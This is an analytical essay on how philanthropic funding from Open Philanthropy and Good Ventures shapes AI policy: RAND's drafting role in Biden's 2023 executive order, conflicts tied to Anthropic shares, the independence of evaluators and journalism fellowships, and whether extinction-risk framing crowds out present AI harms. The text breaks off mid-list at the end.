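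On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups established by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. He attached a detailed plan for licences that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He wrote that the plan was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it, and his name, off the public internet. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said the document was not yet final. That is a good reason not to publish a draft, but it is weaker once about 40 congressional staff have the draft, because they can act on it while nobody outside can object.

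The timing makes instruction unlikely. Alstott already had a detailed plan in the month of the first AI gift, and he had worked with Matheny in the Biden White House before that. (Gifts take time to arrange, so RAND may have known that the money was coming.)

Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee that summer. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the record of its June hearing, lists him alongside a venture capitalist, the head of Hugging Face and Dewey Murdick of CSET. In September Alstott and Murdick testified to a Senate panel, and Senator Mitt Romney said such testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

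Section 4 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the government when they trained very large AI models and to share their safety test results. The threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) summarises the Politico story that revealed RAND's part in drafting the order. In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz wrote that, days before the signing, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help. Cruz also cited Politico's report that Alstott and colleagues had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4.

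RAND's spokesman, Hiday, described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions, and RAND later said that Matheny had no role in writing the order. Hiday also told Politico that RAND has "strict guidelines" to keep funders from influencing its analysis. Such guidelines can stop funders from telling analysts what to conclude, but not from choosing which work to support before the analysis starts.

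The drafts are far better evidence of influence on officials than anything known about Horizon's fellows. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony. But Alstott testified only six weeks before the signing, when RAND may already have been helping with the draft, so he could have been describing work in progress. The White House also had other sources for these ideas, since it had obtained voluntary promises on safety testing from leading AI companies in July. And the order fell well short of Alstott's plan, because it required companies to report their models but did not require them to get permission to build them.

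*The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a Politico newsletter, reported a wave of concern within RAND about the think tank's ties to donors.

### The House Science Committee's letter

The executive order's new AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency. On 2 November 2023, NIST staff told House Science Committee staff that the agency intended to give AI safety research grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. NIST staff did not mention the plan at a public listening session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

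Three days after that briefing, three Republicans and three Democrats on the committee wrote to the agency to complain. They included the chairman, Frank Lucas, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Valerie Foushee's office, quotes their view that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and had not been revised in response to expert critics. They expected outside groups to meet the same scientific standards as other recipients of federal research money.

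The members of Congress did not name RAND as a planned recipient. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* based that claim on two unnamed people, an AI researcher and a policy professional at a large technology company. A spokeswoman for Lucas would neither confirm nor deny it, and RAND did not respond. NIST said it was exploring a competitive process and had not made any decisions.

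The six members' quoted complaints concern quality and procedure, while the policy professional objected to the donor. The members' word "self-referential" would fit a field whose people were chosen for agreeing with one another, since such people tend to cite one another, but it would also fit a young field with few researchers.

In a footnote, the members listed a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of research without academic peer review. RAND published the full results in January 2024. Teams that planned a mock biological attack with help from the chatbots of the time did no better than teams with only the internet. A donor who wanted alarming findings about AI and biology would be unlikely to have asked for this result.

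### Cruz's letter to RAND, and the repeal

Cruz set out two theories in a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024. The first was that RAND was serving AI companies that would benefit from the order. The second was that RAND had earlier helped the administration censor social media. That theory rested on RAND's federal contracts to study misinformation and has little to do with longtermist donors.

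Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. Its money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, and it had given money to OpenAI. He also wrongly described Matheny as a current member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares and help choose the company's board. Matheny had left in December 2023 to avoid the appearance of a conflict with RAND's policy work. RAND had said earlier that it reviewed the seat for conflicts and that he was a "financially disinterested trustee".

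Cruz's most useful request was for the names of RAND staff whom other organisations had paid since January 2021. The list would have shown whether any of them had advised the White House. He asked for a reply by 27 September, but none seems to be public.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The safety institute survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Representative Jay Obernolte, who had signed the House letter, planned in 2026 to write the centre into law, according to MeriTalk. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Trump's advisers, who had attacked Biden's AI safety efforts, were close to adopting many of the same policies. A new president could undo the work of RAND and its allies in a day, but officials with no loyalty to those donors later moved to restore parts of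 it for their own reasons.

### CSET and the Johns Hopkins centre

RAND existed for decades before Open Philanthropy and could continue without its funding. CSET could not have opened without funding on the scale of the $55 million it received ahead of its 2019 launch, and it received another $42 million in 2021. CSET spokesperson Tessa Baker told Politico that the centre kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised the harms of present-day AI.

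A group with one donor has the most to lose by annoying it, although a large grant paid over several years gives staff some freedom until renewal approaches. A CSET report that recommended against something Open Philanthropy wanted would be better evidence of independence than a spokesperson's assurance. Nobody seems to have searched CSET's publications for one. Even if there are several, Open Philanthropy still decided that Washington would have a large new institute on technology and security and chose its first director. This is an especially clear case of selection, because the donor created a new participant in the debate instead of choosing an existing one to fund.

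The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a biosecurity grantee of Open Philanthropy, was founded in 1998 by D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox. In 2001 it helped run Dark Winter, an exercise in which former senior officials responded to a simulated smallpox attack on the United States. Its staff were warning about deliberate epidemics long before Open Philanthropy existed, so their concern did not originate with the donor.

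The money may still have shifted the centre's emphasis. In 2017, after Open Philanthropy had begun funding it, the centre published a working definition of "global catastrophic biological risks", a category very close to the donor's own. Experts who already feared epidemics could adopt the phrase sincerely, and officials would then hear it from a respected medical institution.

### Fear of losing a grant

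In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the dominant ideas in the study of existential risk. Cremer wrote at the time that it was the most emotionally draining paper they had ever written, and that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors because of it.

The published paper was version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed it, and Cremer and Kemp had chosen about half of them for their expected scepticism. Many reviewers engaged fairly and improved the argument. Others accused the pair of bad intentions, and some tried to stop publication. Cremer said these people acted largely from fear of offending important funders who shared the views the paper criticised. Senior scholars told the pair privately that they could lose access to funders such as Open Philanthropy if they criticised central figures in effective altruism. Cremer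 said she and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified.

The same reviewers had told the authors that the movement already contained diverse views and welcomed criticism, and that the dominant approach the paper described did not exist. William MacAskill responded publicly that he was pained to hear that people had discouraged the paper, and he offered to help fund in-depth criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. In 2022 effective altruists also ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes for criticism of the movement.

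This is one side's account of private conversations with unnamed people, and the paper was published. But fear can change what scholars write even if no donor has ever punished anyone, so the donors' good behaviour doesn't rebut the claim. One published paper doesn't rebut it either, because the papers scholars decide not to write leave no record. Cremer said several people had thanked them for making arguments they agreed with but would not make under their own names.

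MacAskill's offer would help a scholar who needs a grant to write criticism, but it would do less for one who worries that her criticism will hurt her centre's next application on another subject. Funders reject many proposals and seldom explain at length, so if the application fails, she can't tell whether her criticism was the reason.

A fair test of independence would compare public critics' success in later funding rounds with that of similar scholars who stayed quiet, but no one has published one. Open Philanthropy's staff collected examples of colleagues and grantees criticising the leading AI companies, and Luke Muehlhauser, who led its AI governance grantmaking, posted them. He had to withdraw some because two of the writers worked for a Vox section that Open Philanthropy had never funded. Criticising an AI company is also easier than criticising the donor, unless the donor owns part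 of the company.

The Center for AI Safety, which received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022, did attack such a company when it signed a public statement against Anthropic in November 2026, just before the company's stock market listing. Its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) contrasts the company's safety branding with what it calls a reckless attempt to build AI that improves itself. The old grant clearly did not keep the group silent. But according to Benjamin Todd in 2025, the group was no longer funded by Good Ventures, so it risked little by speaking out. The statement would be much stronger evidence of independence if it came from a group that still relied on Good Ventures for most of its budget.

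### What Good Ventures will not fund

Donors also shape a field by what they refuse to fund. When Good Ventures narrowed its giving in 2024, the effect on conservative groups was unclear, and some effective altruists came to believe that Good Ventures would avoid any policy work even slightly right of centre.

After the Republican victories that November, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but said the belief that it was averse to everything right of centre was an exaggeration. He said the boundaries were fuzzy and might move, that Good Ventures still funded work that dealt with Republicans, including Horizon's fellows, and that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended right-of-centre projects to other donors. He also said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available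 for conservative groups working on catastrophic AI risk, but that there were too few good proposals. When a reader asked which kinds of advocacy he meant, he seems not to have answered.

One critic in the discussion replied that Good Ventures supplied about 95 per cent of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced, so a referral elsewhere was worth little. Muehlhauser denied this, including for his own team. The critic conceded that the share might be much lower in AI governance, where he could see less. By 2025 the overall figure was out of date, because about a fifth of the money came from other donors.

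A group with a good conservative proposal could therefore probably find money. But its founders have to choose their politics before they apply, and they know the largest donor has limits it hasn't spelled out. Some may censor themselves before receiving any money, by moving towards the centre or never starting the group. If the largest donor published its limits, other donors could at least see which gaps they need to fill.

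### The Anthropic shares and the personal ties

Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. He told Politico that his aim, as in his philanthropy, was to address the safety of transformative AI. He moved the stake to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner.

The personal ties go back further. In 2023 Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's four-member board, although Open Philanthropy said he had no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, the chief executive. Karnofsky was an unpaid adviser to the evaluator METR, which discloses that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife (*Holden Karnofsky*).

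Open Philanthropy also had links to OpenAI. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, which Levine described as support for safety work, not an equity investment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016.

These ties are unusually close for a funder of policy advice. Even if they grew out of a shared cause in a small community, as the donors say, they could still affect judgement. Muehlhauser, who recommended several of the RAND gifts, has written that since 2010 he has thought superintelligence would probably kill or disempower everyone if anyone built it under something like current conditions. He formed that opinion more than a decade before Anthropic existed, and it explains the grants more simply than the shares do.

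### Who would gain from licences

Critics thought that advice to adopt licensing would raise the value of the donor's investment, as one would expect if the advisers shared the donor's financial interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that few companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench existing ones such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

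Levine replied that rules on the most advanced models would impose special costs on companies with vast resources and give start-ups and independent researchers an advantage, because their less dangerous systems would not need a licence.

Suppose a licence costs $5 million in testing and legal work and applies only to models that cost over $100 million to train. A start-up that stays small, with a $20 million model, pays nothing, as Levine says. But a company trying to catch up by moving from a $90 million model to a $110 million one pays about 5 per cent extra, while a company spending $1 billion pays only half of one per cent extra, which is the kind of disadvantage Raji fears. If the threshold stays fixed while training budgets grow, more and more companies will face this disadvantage.

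Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic does not fit the critics' theory well. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, tweeted in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Altman, the head of Anthropic's main rival, had urged Congress to adopt it. Researchers with Open Philanthropy funding were therefore promoting a rule that a leader of a company Moskovitz had invested in publicly rejected. Companies do sometimes publicly oppose rules that would benefit them, but anyone who thinks Moskovitz's shares drove the researchers' advice has to explain why it conflicted with Clark's public position.

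Licensing still lost support. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports that Obernolte called licensing "the wrong path" in April 2024, after months of conversations with IBM and its allies.

### Evaluators and reporters

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive promised to give employee-like access to outside evaluators such as METR. Critics then extended the charge of dependence on donors to the evaluators and to a fellowship that trains journalists to cover AI.

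Bass (2026), a commentator on X, claimed that Good Ventures' stake in Anthropic had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about sixteen months and now made up most of its portfolio. He called Good Ventures the overwhelming funder of a network that included METR and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. He argued that these groups would lose their funding if Anthropic failed, so they could not judge it honestly and the evaluator was in effect on the company's payroll.

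This is wrong about METR, which names many donors, including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, but neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses their models for free. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once described a less strict rule, writing as elizabethbarnes that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees within limits and was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

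METR does have a weaker connection to Anthropic. It lists recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and both Tallinn and Moskovitz, who finance it, invested early in Anthropic. METR names its donors but not the amounts they gave, so outsiders can't tell how much of its money came from people whose wealth Anthropic has increased.

METR's personal ties to AI companies are a stronger objection. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to withdraw. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi 2026) reports that a lead outside investigator of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined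 the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR answered that he joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and that people from the leading laboratories are well suited to judge the models.

Small fields do produce such ties, but that excuse would be easier to accept if outsiders could check the work. On 4 December 2026, White (2026), the head of Anthropic's UK business, refused to give a British parliamentary committee the unredacted version of METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. She accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

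Bass's theory fits two other evaluators better. SecureBio, an Open Philanthropy grantee, now evaluates Anthropic's models. Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI, Anthropic's chief rival, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Both therefore have a donor whose partner foundation gains when Anthropic does well. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it assesses or depend on it financially or operationally, but these conditions don't cover the evaluator's donors.

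The Tarbell Center depends heavily on one funder, Coefficient, which provided $23.1 million of its $26 million, or 89 per cent, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* describes three months of training followed by nine months in a newsroom, with past hosts including CBS News and TIME. The centre has also pledged $10 million by the end of 2027 for grants to newsrooms and other reporting, according to Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, made a charge similar to Bass's.

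A centre with this funder may well attract reporters who already take AI risk seriously. Showing that the shares influence their stories would require further evidence, such as gentler coverage of Anthropic than of OpenAI, and neither critic has published such a comparison. Bass also says that alarming stories help Anthropic by making its models sound powerful. But no finding could count in a group's favour if reassuring ones prove that it is captured and alarming ones prove that it is selling hype.

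### What moving the shares to a foundation changed

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, expected people to answer such charges by pointing out that some billionaires had moved their stakes into charities. He asked readers to imagine BP and Shell as the companies, a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" and evaluators called "Cleaner Futures", and doubted that a nonprofit in the middle would reassure anyone. (He also thinks warnings that AI will destroy humanity are the work of cranks, so he has less use than most for the evaluators' advice.)

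Even after the transfer, the foundation's budget depends on the share price, because American private foundations must generally pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year. That is $25 million on a stake of $500 million, and $385 million on Bass's figure of $7.7 billion, which is nearly as much as Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. The transfer was meant to deal with the conflict of interest, but the rise in the share price since then has made the conflict much larger.

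A single evaluator still has little financial incentive to soften a report. If a critical report cut Anthropic's value by 1 per cent, the foundation would lose $77 million and its minimum payout would fall by $3.85 million a year. A grantee that received 1 per cent of the grants would lose $38,500 a year, surely less than the damage from being caught softening a report. The grantmaker has a larger stake, and it also chooses which evaluators to fund. It could favour polite ones for years without ever asking them to change a sentence.

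A collapse in the value of AI companies would affect the whole field. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose 80 per cent of their value within two years, and suspected that Moskovitz and Tallinn were heavily exposed. A fall of that size would cut the $385 million to $77 million.

Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, so the foundation should be able to sell its shares once any restrictions on early shareholders expire. Selling them, or giving them to a charity outside the field as Coefficient has promised to do with stakes of its own, would remove most of the financial conflict. Neither step would affect the marriages, friendships and shared offices. Auditors and judges with such ties step aside, whereas METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest.

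## Whether donors' priorities push other risks off the agenda

An adviser who is honest, independent and open about her funding can still leave the public worse off if a minister would otherwise have spent the time on something more serious. Critics usually call this distraction. The more exact term is agenda displacement, meaning that attention to one risk reduces the attention officials give to another.

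AI-ethics researchers mostly complain that talk of extinction crowds out harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring software, faked images and lost privacy. Some people who study catastrophes in general worry instead that AI and engineered pandemics, the donors' favourites, crowd out nuclear war, climate change and ordinary disasters. Either complaint needs three premises:

1. Officials have limited attention, so more for one risk means less for another.
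2. Advocates whom the donors fund actually move that attention.
3. The risk that lost attention mattered more than the one that gained it.

Suppose a legislative committee plans ten hearings on present-day technology problems, and a campaign then persuades it to hold three on extinction. If the committee still holds ten in all, present-day problems lose three. If the campaign makes AI so prominent that the committee holds fifteen, present-day problems gain two, although their share falls from 100 to 80 per cent. Critics tend to quote shares and defenders totals, but identifying displacement also requires knowing how many hearings the committee would have held without the campaign.

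### The complaint in Washington

Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who feared that licensing would entrench the big AI companies, also objected to the focus on speculative harms behind the proposal. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, she called that focus "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She expected it to steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and towards policies she considered "fundamentally inappropriate".

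A rule can be aimed at the wrong thing even when Congress has plenty of time. The reporting rule in President Biden's 2023 order, for example, covered only models trained with enormous amounts of computing power. A program that sorts job applications needs far less, so one that rejected every applicant over fifty would not be covered.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University made the argument about attention more directly. He said Congress had little patience for technology issues, and described a feeling that advocates would get only "one shot" before it lost interest. If he is right, a donor who decides what Congress hears about before then has a great deal of influence over which risks it considers. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks at the same time as other effects of AI. That is true of analysts, but it doesn't address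 Venkatasubramanian's concern about the limited attention of Congress.

### Whose terms define "safety"

Officials can also lose sight of a problem because the name of their programme doesn't cover it. In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson asked in *Science* who was setting the terms of AI safety. Nelson had run the White House science office when it published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. According to Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, they opposed a narrow technical approach and wanted a "sociotechnical" one, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it.

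An engineer might call a chatbot safe because it refuses to explain how to make nerve gas. If a welfare office then uses the same chatbot to reject claims and offers no way to appeal, the harm comes from the office's rules as much as from the model. A safety institute that tests only models would miss this harm.

Governments' definitions of AI safety differ in which harms they cover. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) points out that the White House blueprint counted discrimination and bias among the harms that safe systems should prevent. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the largest models, focused on disasters such as mass casualties. Both used the word "safety", but officials following one would do quite different work from officials following the other.

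In a speech timed for Britain's AI summit, Vice President Kamala Harris said that safety covered threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. But Brian Chen, policy director of the research group Data & Society, thought that a narrower meaning, limited to threats to humanity, was prevailing. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) argued that the speech tied policymaking to the idea of "safe AI", whose terms a well-funded community had set.

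Some people think the displacement runs the other way, with other concerns crowding out catastrophic risks. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, told Semafor that people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion) benefited from blurring the meaning of "safety" (*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*). He thought it absurd to put the survival of civilisation in the same category as the diversity of faces in AI-generated images.

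*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) makes a more conciliatory proposal. It argues on philosophical grounds for dropping the boundary, treating any work that prevents harm from AI as safety work, and judging each project on its merits. According to Stanford HAI (2024), a workshop that Lazar helped organise in November 2023 had already brought together AI safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability. The workshop is good evidence that the two groups can talk, but it doesn't show that they could agree on how to divide a budget.

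### AlgorithmWatch's argument

AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group based in Berlin and Zurich, accepts in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) that long-term risks matter and that work on present and future risks could in theory be complementary. It argues that the two kinds of work conflict when longtermists multiply even a small chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live.

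If ten million billion people might one day live, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves ten million lives in expectation, a benefit that no law against biased hiring software could match. Loi and colleagues add that the probabilities in such calculations come from expert opinion, because there is no data on how often superintelligent machines destroy civilisations. They also say that a right to equal treatment doesn't belong in the calculation, because on many moral views a benefit elsewhere can't simply outweigh it.

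This is a good objection to anyone who decides by that calculation alone, but the largest donor, Coefficient Giving, doesn't. It promised about as much to GiveWell's health programmes in 2026 as to catastrophic risks, which would make no sense if it thought a tiny risk of extinction outweighed every present concern. The objection is stronger when applied to Coefficient's AI budget, where biased software is not a priority.

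Loi and colleagues also say that longtermism suits AI companies because it directs attention to risks that don't threaten their current profits. That became harder to believe in 2024, when OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a bill about such risks, because it would have imposed duties on them immediately.

The critics' explanation of why politicians like to talk about extinction risk is more persuasive. A minister who warns about extinction appears neutral and makes few enemies, because nobody is in favour of it. Restricting automated hiring or policing would require the minister to take sides between employers and workers, or between the police and the people they stop.

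### Britain in 2023

The British government's AI policy shifted towards safety within a few months. In March 2023 it published a "pro-innovation" white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. In April it promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, meant largely to help Britain build and adopt its own models. In June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a global summit on AI safety. By September the taskforce had become the Frontier AI Taskforce and concentrated on testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute.

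The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Three of its four round tables on risk covered misuse of the most advanced models, sudden jumps in their abilities and loss of human control. The fourth covered effects on society, including democracy, civil rights and fairness.

In ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), Dragoș Tudorache, who was then steering the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, said that Sunak only began sounding the alarm after an open letter that March. The Future of Life Institute, whose early money came from Elon Musk, had organised the letter, which called for a pause in training the most powerful models. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, then an Open Philanthropy grantee, published a one-sentence warning about extinction. Sunak announced the summit about a week later.

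If Tudorache was right, money from a few donors helped to move a government through two public letters. But there were other influences. On 24 May Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and his office listed existential threats among the subjects they discussed. Sunak also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, and many researchers told the same reporters that the summit was a way of courting those companies.

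Just before the summit, The Citizens, a British journalism nonprofit, published profiles of four people connected to the taskforce. Paul Christiano, a member of the advisory board, had worked on safety at OpenAI until 2021. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, he was working at OpenAI, advising Open Philanthropy and living with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. David Krueger, one of two expert researchers on the taskforce, had received five grants totaling $2.34 million from effective altruist funders, including $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy and $880,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

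The other two, Matt Clifford and Yoshua Bengio, had ties to industry. Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investment company that two founders of DeepMind had invested in. Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, directed Mila, a Montreal institute that had received $10 million from Google since 2016. Krueger had also helped Mila get $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy, less than a quarter of what Google gave.

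*Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), the Byline Times article based on these findings, reports that the grants went to Krueger "personally". That word is probably misleading, because research grants normally go through a university and pay for students and computers. The advisory board also had members with no such ties, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. The Citizens documented connections, not advice, and no published minute or memo shows Christiano or Krueger arguing for a narrower agenda.

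Byline Times asked the department how the taskforce managed conflicts of interest but got no answer. The government had said that the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, was responsible for dealing with his own interests, and that all appointments followed the department's normal policy. A Lords committee had also asked Hogarth about conflicts and was still pursuing the matter with the department's top civil servant in late November.

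Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, answered the criticism of the summit's priorities by saying that Sunak had chosen extreme risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums, such as the Group of Seven, which published a voluntary code for AI companies the same week. The summit's organisers had given a similar reason beforehand, adding that bias, misinformation and lost jobs were best handled through existing international processes and each country's own laws. This is a sensible reason for narrowing a two-day meeting, but a weaker defence of British policy as a whole, because the white paper had proposed no new domestic law on those subjects.

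On 28 November, the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, whether the government had shifted towards "safety first" after the white paper (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). "I do acknowledge that," he replied, but he thought the choice between safety and innovation was a false one.

In the same session, Camrose put the AI Safety Institute's budget at about £65 million a year, or £400 million by the end of the decade. A separate team in the department, the central AI risk function, covered every kind of AI risk and was due to publish a risk register. When a member asked for that team's budget, the official responsible for AI regulation didn't know it. Early in 2024 the government gave existing regulators, which handle matters such as discrimination and privacy, £10 million to prepare for AI.

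In the same year, the government disbanded two older sources of advice, the AI Council and the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Camrose said their members' terms had ended and quarterly meetings were too slow, and he praised the council's contribution to the white paper. When the Bishop of Leeds asked whether the new institute employed ethicists, Camrose did not know. An official added that the institute would test for harms to society and that Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in algorithmic bias from the old ethics board, was now working with it.

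Britain visibly spent far more on extreme risks than on the regulators who deal with everyday ones. But the £100 million that started the taskforce had been meant for building and adopting AI, so it's less clear that the regulators lost anything. The focus on extreme risks most plainly displaced industrial policy, which was also the Lords committee's complaint. Its report, summarised in UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future* (2024), found that the government had "skewed too far towards a narrow view of AI safety" and asked for more attention to opportunities.

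The committee also cared about present harms and wanted quick action on cyberattacks, faked child abuse images and discrimination. It considered fears of extinction exaggerated and said they must not distract from more immediate priorities (Whittaker, *Large language models and generative AI*). But it asked for mandatory tests of the riskiest models and for warning signs of catastrophes that might kill thousands. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told the committee in a letter that the government's strategy was balanced (Donelan, 2024).

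In the November 2024 House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI*, a speaker objected that only seven of the report's 259 paragraphs dealt with existential risk.

### What extinction headlines do to the public

The best experimental evidence on distraction comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly American. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten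 years, or how much they would matter.

People who read headlines about AI causing extinction generally cared no less about bias, misinformation and job losses than the control group did, which suggests that such stories don't distract people from these immediate harms. The headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment they also raised the rating for immediate harms, by 0.18 points. All the groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to.

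In the second experiment, which recruited 1,500 British and 1,500 American participants, people who had read extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would expect. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those tests would look significant by luck even if none of the hypotheses were true. After they adjusted for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third experiment, with 4,800 Americans, found a small and statistically insignificant change in the opposite direction. The fall was therefore probably a fluke, although the third experiment had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect specific to them.

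The study doesn't settle the matter, although *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats it as if it does. People answering a survey can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a committee that spends a morning on one danger can't spend that morning on another. The participants also read a handful of headlines once, whereas officials hear from the same advocates for months and may employ some of them.

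The public and officials also seem to respond to different messages. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that want the public more engaged with AI policy, concluded that messages about extinction had not mobilised people for long. Messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damaged mental health, raised concern more. In 2023, however, Sunak went from a pro-innovation white paper to a summit about losing control of AI in little more than two months, so an argument can evidently influence a prime minister without moving most voters. An experiment could test much more directly whether attention to extinction displaces other risks by giving half of a group of committee staff a briefing on extinction, then asking the whole group to fill three hearing slots.

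### Counting bills and meetings

Congress's AI agenda looks quite different from Bletchley's. From September to December 2023, the Senate held nine closed "Insight Forums" on AI. Judging by their titles, five were about present-day matters: work, high-impact uses such as health care and finance, elections, privacy and liability, and transparency and copyright. Only one was about "doomsday scenarios". The other three were a general opening session and forums on innovation and national security.

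This complicates one of AlgorithmWatch's examples. Loi and colleagues cite the placement of Max Katz, a fellow Open Philanthropy's programme sent to Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, and note that Heinrich later became one of the four senators who led the forums. They call this a direct channel of influence. But Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, so he was an obvious choice anyway, and the forums he helped run spent most of their time on subjects AlgorithmWatch cares about.

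Members of Congress also kept introducing bills about present harms after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. Between June and November they made bipartisan proposals on seven such subjects, including liability for AI-generated content, workers' rights, deepfakes and interference in elections. Introducing a bill takes little effort, so this shows interest more than priority. But Congress did pass a law on one of these subjects, after what was supposed to be its one chance to legislate on AI. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

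General laws on algorithmic bias have fared worse, but they were already failing. The Algorithmic Accountability Act died in Congress after its introduction in 2019 and again after its reintroduction in 2022, before most members had heard anyone warn about extinction from AI. When the four senators published their road map for AI policy in May 2024, its most conspicuous request was $32 billion a year for research and development, and advocates of rules on bias found little in it to like. A focus on economic growth is much more likely than concern about extinction to have pushed their priorities aside.

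Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tested the distraction argument premise by premise. In their reconstruction, extinction talk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
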